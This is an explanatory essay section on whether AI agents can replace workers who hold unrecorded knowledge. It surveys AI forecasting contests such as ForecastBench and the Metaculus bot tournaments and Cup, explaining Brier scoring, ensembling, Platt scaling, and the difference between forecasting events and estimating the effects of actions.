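People often object that all these benchmarks leave out what an experienced worker knows but has never written down. Patwardhan and colleagues accept this, and excluded tasks that need a lot of such knowledge or communication between people. In early work at METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the programmers who maintained it, which suggests how much this knowledge can matter. A test that compares an agent with a skilled newcomer therefore sets a much lower standard than one that compares it with the person who already has the job.

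Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, makes a broader version of the objection. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he divides software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something a person can take responsibility for. He says writing code was perhaps a third of the work before AI, and AI has sped up only that part. If the rest took as long as before, a system that wrote code instantly would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

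Narayanan also distinguishes reliability from missing knowledge. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 per cent of tasks, or fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten. An employer can give the first agent the tasks it always gets right. The second would complete five daily bread orders without a mistake only about 17 per cent of the time. His team found that the accuracy of leading models rose steeply over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

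The reply to the objection is that somebody can supply the missing context, or the agent can learn it. GPT-5 did better on GDPval when the request included details a colleague would know. In Project Vend, the inventory system supplied the cost of each item, which the first agent had often failed to look up. *EdgeBench* argues for learning on the grounds that private records and internal tools never appear in training data. Its agents improved when they could act on feedback. New employees also lack this knowledge at first and pick it up over a few months.

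Narayanan agrees that people can make such knowledge available to AI systems, but expects the wider adaptation to take decades. Decades seems too long for work that already leaves a record, such as supplier emails or past orders, which a company could hand over in an afternoon. His estimate is more plausible for knowledge that nobody has recorded. For example, an owner may not realise that she orders less bread when the football team plays away, and so would leave it out of the instructions.

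An agent could learn this from the sales figures, but only after enough away matches, and each wrong order in the meantime would cost money. It could also ask people, as a new manager would. In Project Vend, customers told the agent a lot about what they wanted, but some of them were trying to get a discount.

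## Forecasting contests on real events

Forecasting contests test prediction alone. An entrant estimates the probability of a real event, such as a company filing to sell shares before a certain date, and the estimate is scored against the outcome. An agent that runs a shop, by contrast, can fail because it predicts badly or because it acts badly on a good prediction, and the shop's accounts rarely show which.

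Most people judge probabilities poorly, but these contests have strong human baselines. Superforecasters are people with consistently good results in earlier contests. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

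### The Brier score

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, $(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

If the true chance of the event is $p$, the expected score is

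$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term on the right is smallest when the forecaster reports the true chance, so exaggerating worsens the expected score. If the chance is 70 per cent, a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 90 per cent has an expected score of 0.25. The second term depends only on the event, so a better forecaster can't reduce it. This makes scores on different sets of questions hard to compare, because one set may contain more events with a chance close to 50 per cent.

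### Keeping the answers out of reach

A language model may already know how a past event turned out, so researchers have tried asking about events after its training data ends. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that this end date is only an estimate and that later training can add newer facts. Search tools can also return articles written after the event. *AIA Forecaster*, a 2025 report on one system, claimed a score of 0.108 on past questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. But according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, the report acknowledged that 1.65 per cent of the system's search results leaked information.

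The more reliable contests use only questions about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench originally gave AI teams 1,000 questions and 24 hours to answer them, which made answering by hand impractical.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from regularly updated statistics, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people have already bet on the event or estimated its probability. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) says that some of the questions have little practical relevance, such as those about chess players' ratings.

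In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered random selections from a set of 200 questions. They first worked alone, then saw one another's forecasts and discussed them. About eight people forecast each question, and the median of their forecasts scored 0.096, where lower is better. The median forecast from a sample of the public scored 0.121, and the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. By October 2025, GPT-4.5 had reached 0.101 on an updated leaderboard, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters.

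In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was from the company Cassi AI. The superforecasters still ranked first overall when the leading systems first got this close, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by Lightning Rod, which has a competing system. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions alone, and a preliminary leaderboard placed 17 submissions above them on dataset questions.

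The human forecasts all date from 2024, so the AI systems have mostly answered different questions, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The median of several people's forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical individual forecast, so a system that matches the superforecasters' median would probably beat many of them individually.

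### Forecasts that start from a human forecast

For each market question in ForecastBench, entrants receive the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, as the superforecasters did. This price is roughly the probability that other forecasters, mostly human, give the event. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, therefore examines how much each entrant improved on the price.

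ForecastBench now converts the Brier score into an index on which a perfect forecast scores 100 and an uninformed guess scores 50. Dominus calculated the following results for market questions as of August 2026.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
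| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The baseline models had no access to news, so the first row understates what a system with a search tool could do. But the results on market questions do not show that an AI system can match superforecasters without help from a human crowd.

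Traders can profit if their forecasts are more accurate than the market price. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, told reporters that its AI had made 6 per cent since June on $100,000 in the prediction market Kalshi. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of how a typical AI trader would do.

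### Metaculus's professionals

Metaculus runs contests between AI systems, which it calls bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters. It hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It combines the forecasts of the best bots into a team forecast, usually by taking the median, and does the same for the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were better.

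| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The spring contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which the professionals also answered. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Metaculus considers the result a narrow win for the professionals that could be due to chance. In its individual rankings, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

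The gap closed quickly. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems could overtake the professionals by mid-2027, but the projection was for single models with a standard prompt, not teams of specialised bots. The human baseline is changing too, because professional forecasters also use language models. In an experiment with 991 people, using an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent.

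### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to both people and bots. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it has about fifty questions. In spring 2026, Preseen's system finished third. On 5 September an AI system won for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The questions that summer included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would spread to at least five people who had not been on board.

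Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning bot. He says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat the systems of four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hindustan Times does not report the margin or whether the bot used forecasts by people.

The Cup had hundreds of entrants, but many entrants don't take part fully. The spring Cup had 1,130 human entrants, and only 54 forecasters answered more than three quarters of the questions. The prizes are also small, as the human entrants share $5,000. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares the Cup to an exhibition rather than a strict head-to-head contest. With so few questions, luck could easily decide who comes first.

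The scoring may also favour machines, because entrants score higher the longer their forecasts stay close to the right answer. A bot can check the news for every question each hour, while most people can't. This is a real advantage in forecasting, as the fourth step of the argument predicts, but it is different from understanding the events better.

### How the leading systems work

The leading systems differ in detail, but a typical one works like this:

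1. It breaks the question into smaller ones and searches for evidence on each, often using what it finds to choose the next search.
2. It discards material that is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models, often from different developers, each estimate the probability.
4. The system takes the median or has another model reconcile the estimates.
5. It corrects the result for past overconfidence or underconfidence, and may limit how close the forecast can come to 0 or 100 per cent.

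Averaging helps because the models' errors partly cancel. If each of $n$ estimates has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If the errors in the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four estimates cuts the variance to 62.5 per cent of that of a single estimate, and averaging ten cuts it to 55 per cent, but adding more can never cut it below 50 per cent. This is why some developers add a model that tends to make different mistakes from the others. In the spring contest, Metaculus found little difference between teams of two bots and teams of ten, and larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

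The correction in step 5 usually relies on a method called Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the system's earlier forecasts and their outcomes:

$$\ln\frac{f'}{1-f'} = a + b\ln\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

Suppose events that the system forecast at 90 per cent happened only 80 per cent of the time, and events it forecast at 10 per cent happened 20 per cent of the time. Then $a = 0$ and $b \approx 0.63$, and the system should lower a forecast of 70 per cent to about 63 per cent. In Metaculus's analysis, Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average.

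In a survey of bot makers in autumn 2025, 86 per cent of prize winners said they combined several forecasts. Winners made about 28 calls to language models per question, compared with 7 for the others. These are only correlations. Hours of development were almost unrelated to a bot's score. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 7 of the top 10 bot makers in spring 2026 were hobbyists.

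### A wide domain in little detail

These contests cover a very wide domain, including elections, epidemics, spaceflight, lawsuits and sport. But each answer gives only a little information about one outcome, usually over weeks or months. Metaculus's own simple bots receive a summary of the news, consider what would happen if nothing changed, and describe one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to happen. A forecaster can often do well with a historical frequency and a few recent facts, without simulating a whole country.

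Much of the information the systems use also comes from outside the language model. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that removing search from AIA Forecaster made its Brier score 3.6 times worse in a live test. For an Ethiopian election, Preseen's agents read results in Amharic from the election board's documents. *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that a language model can do in half an hour what would take its author a week. So a system doesn't need to store a model of the whole world if it can quickly assemble a small one for each question. It would have more trouble with a small shop, because it would find no news reports about the shop's regular customers and no prediction market on its bread sales.

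The Brier score barely penalises ignorance of rare events. Someone who says a 1-in-100 event is impossible has an expected Brier score only 0.0001 worse than someone who gives the correct probability. Historical frequencies also become less useful when the world changes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year.

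The contests also don't test deciding what to predict, because each question comes already written, with a deadline and exact rules for settling it. A shop owner, by contrast, has to notice that the lease next door is about to expire before asking who might move in. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems can also formulate their own questions, but the contests don't test whether those questions are the right ones.

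### Predicting events and predicting the effects of actions

A manager also needs to know what would happen as a result of a decision, and a good forecast of events doesn't supply that. Suppose the manager of a shop tends to halve the price of bread on wet Fridays, when fewer people come in. The records of 100 Fridays might look like this:

| Weather and price | Fridays | Bread sold out |
|---|---|---|
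| Wet, full price | 10 | 2 |
| Wet, half price | 40 | 16 |
| Dry, full price | 40 | 32 |
| Dry, half price | 10 | 9 |

The bread sold out on 50 per cent of half-price Fridays and 68 per cent of full-price ones. A forecaster who knows only the price should therefore expect a sell-out less often when the price is halved. But in either kind of weather, halving the price makes a sell-out *more* likely. If weather is the only other thing that matters, the manager can find the effect of the price by averaging over the weather $z$ instead of over the days on which each price was used:

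$$P(\text{sells out} \mid \text{set price } a) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{sells out} \mid a, z).$$

This gives 65 per cent if the price is always halved and 50 per cent if it never is. The transition function in the usual framework would also give the right answer if the state included the weather.

The 50 and 68 per cent figures are conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. ForecastBench's 2024 results had shown a related weakness. Adding questions about pairs of events widened the superforecasters' lead over the best model from 0.026 to 0.054, even though Karger and colleagues calculated the superforecasters' answers as if the events in each pair were independent.

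An AI system could try to estimate the effect of an action by making conditional forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast but not for a machine. The method still fails if the system leaves out an important circumstance, just as the bread records would mislead a manager who had not noted the weather.

Such estimates are hard to check because nobody can replay a real day with one decision changed. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how the outcomes differ. They can then compare the decision's true effect with an AI system's prediction, although only in a closed domain.
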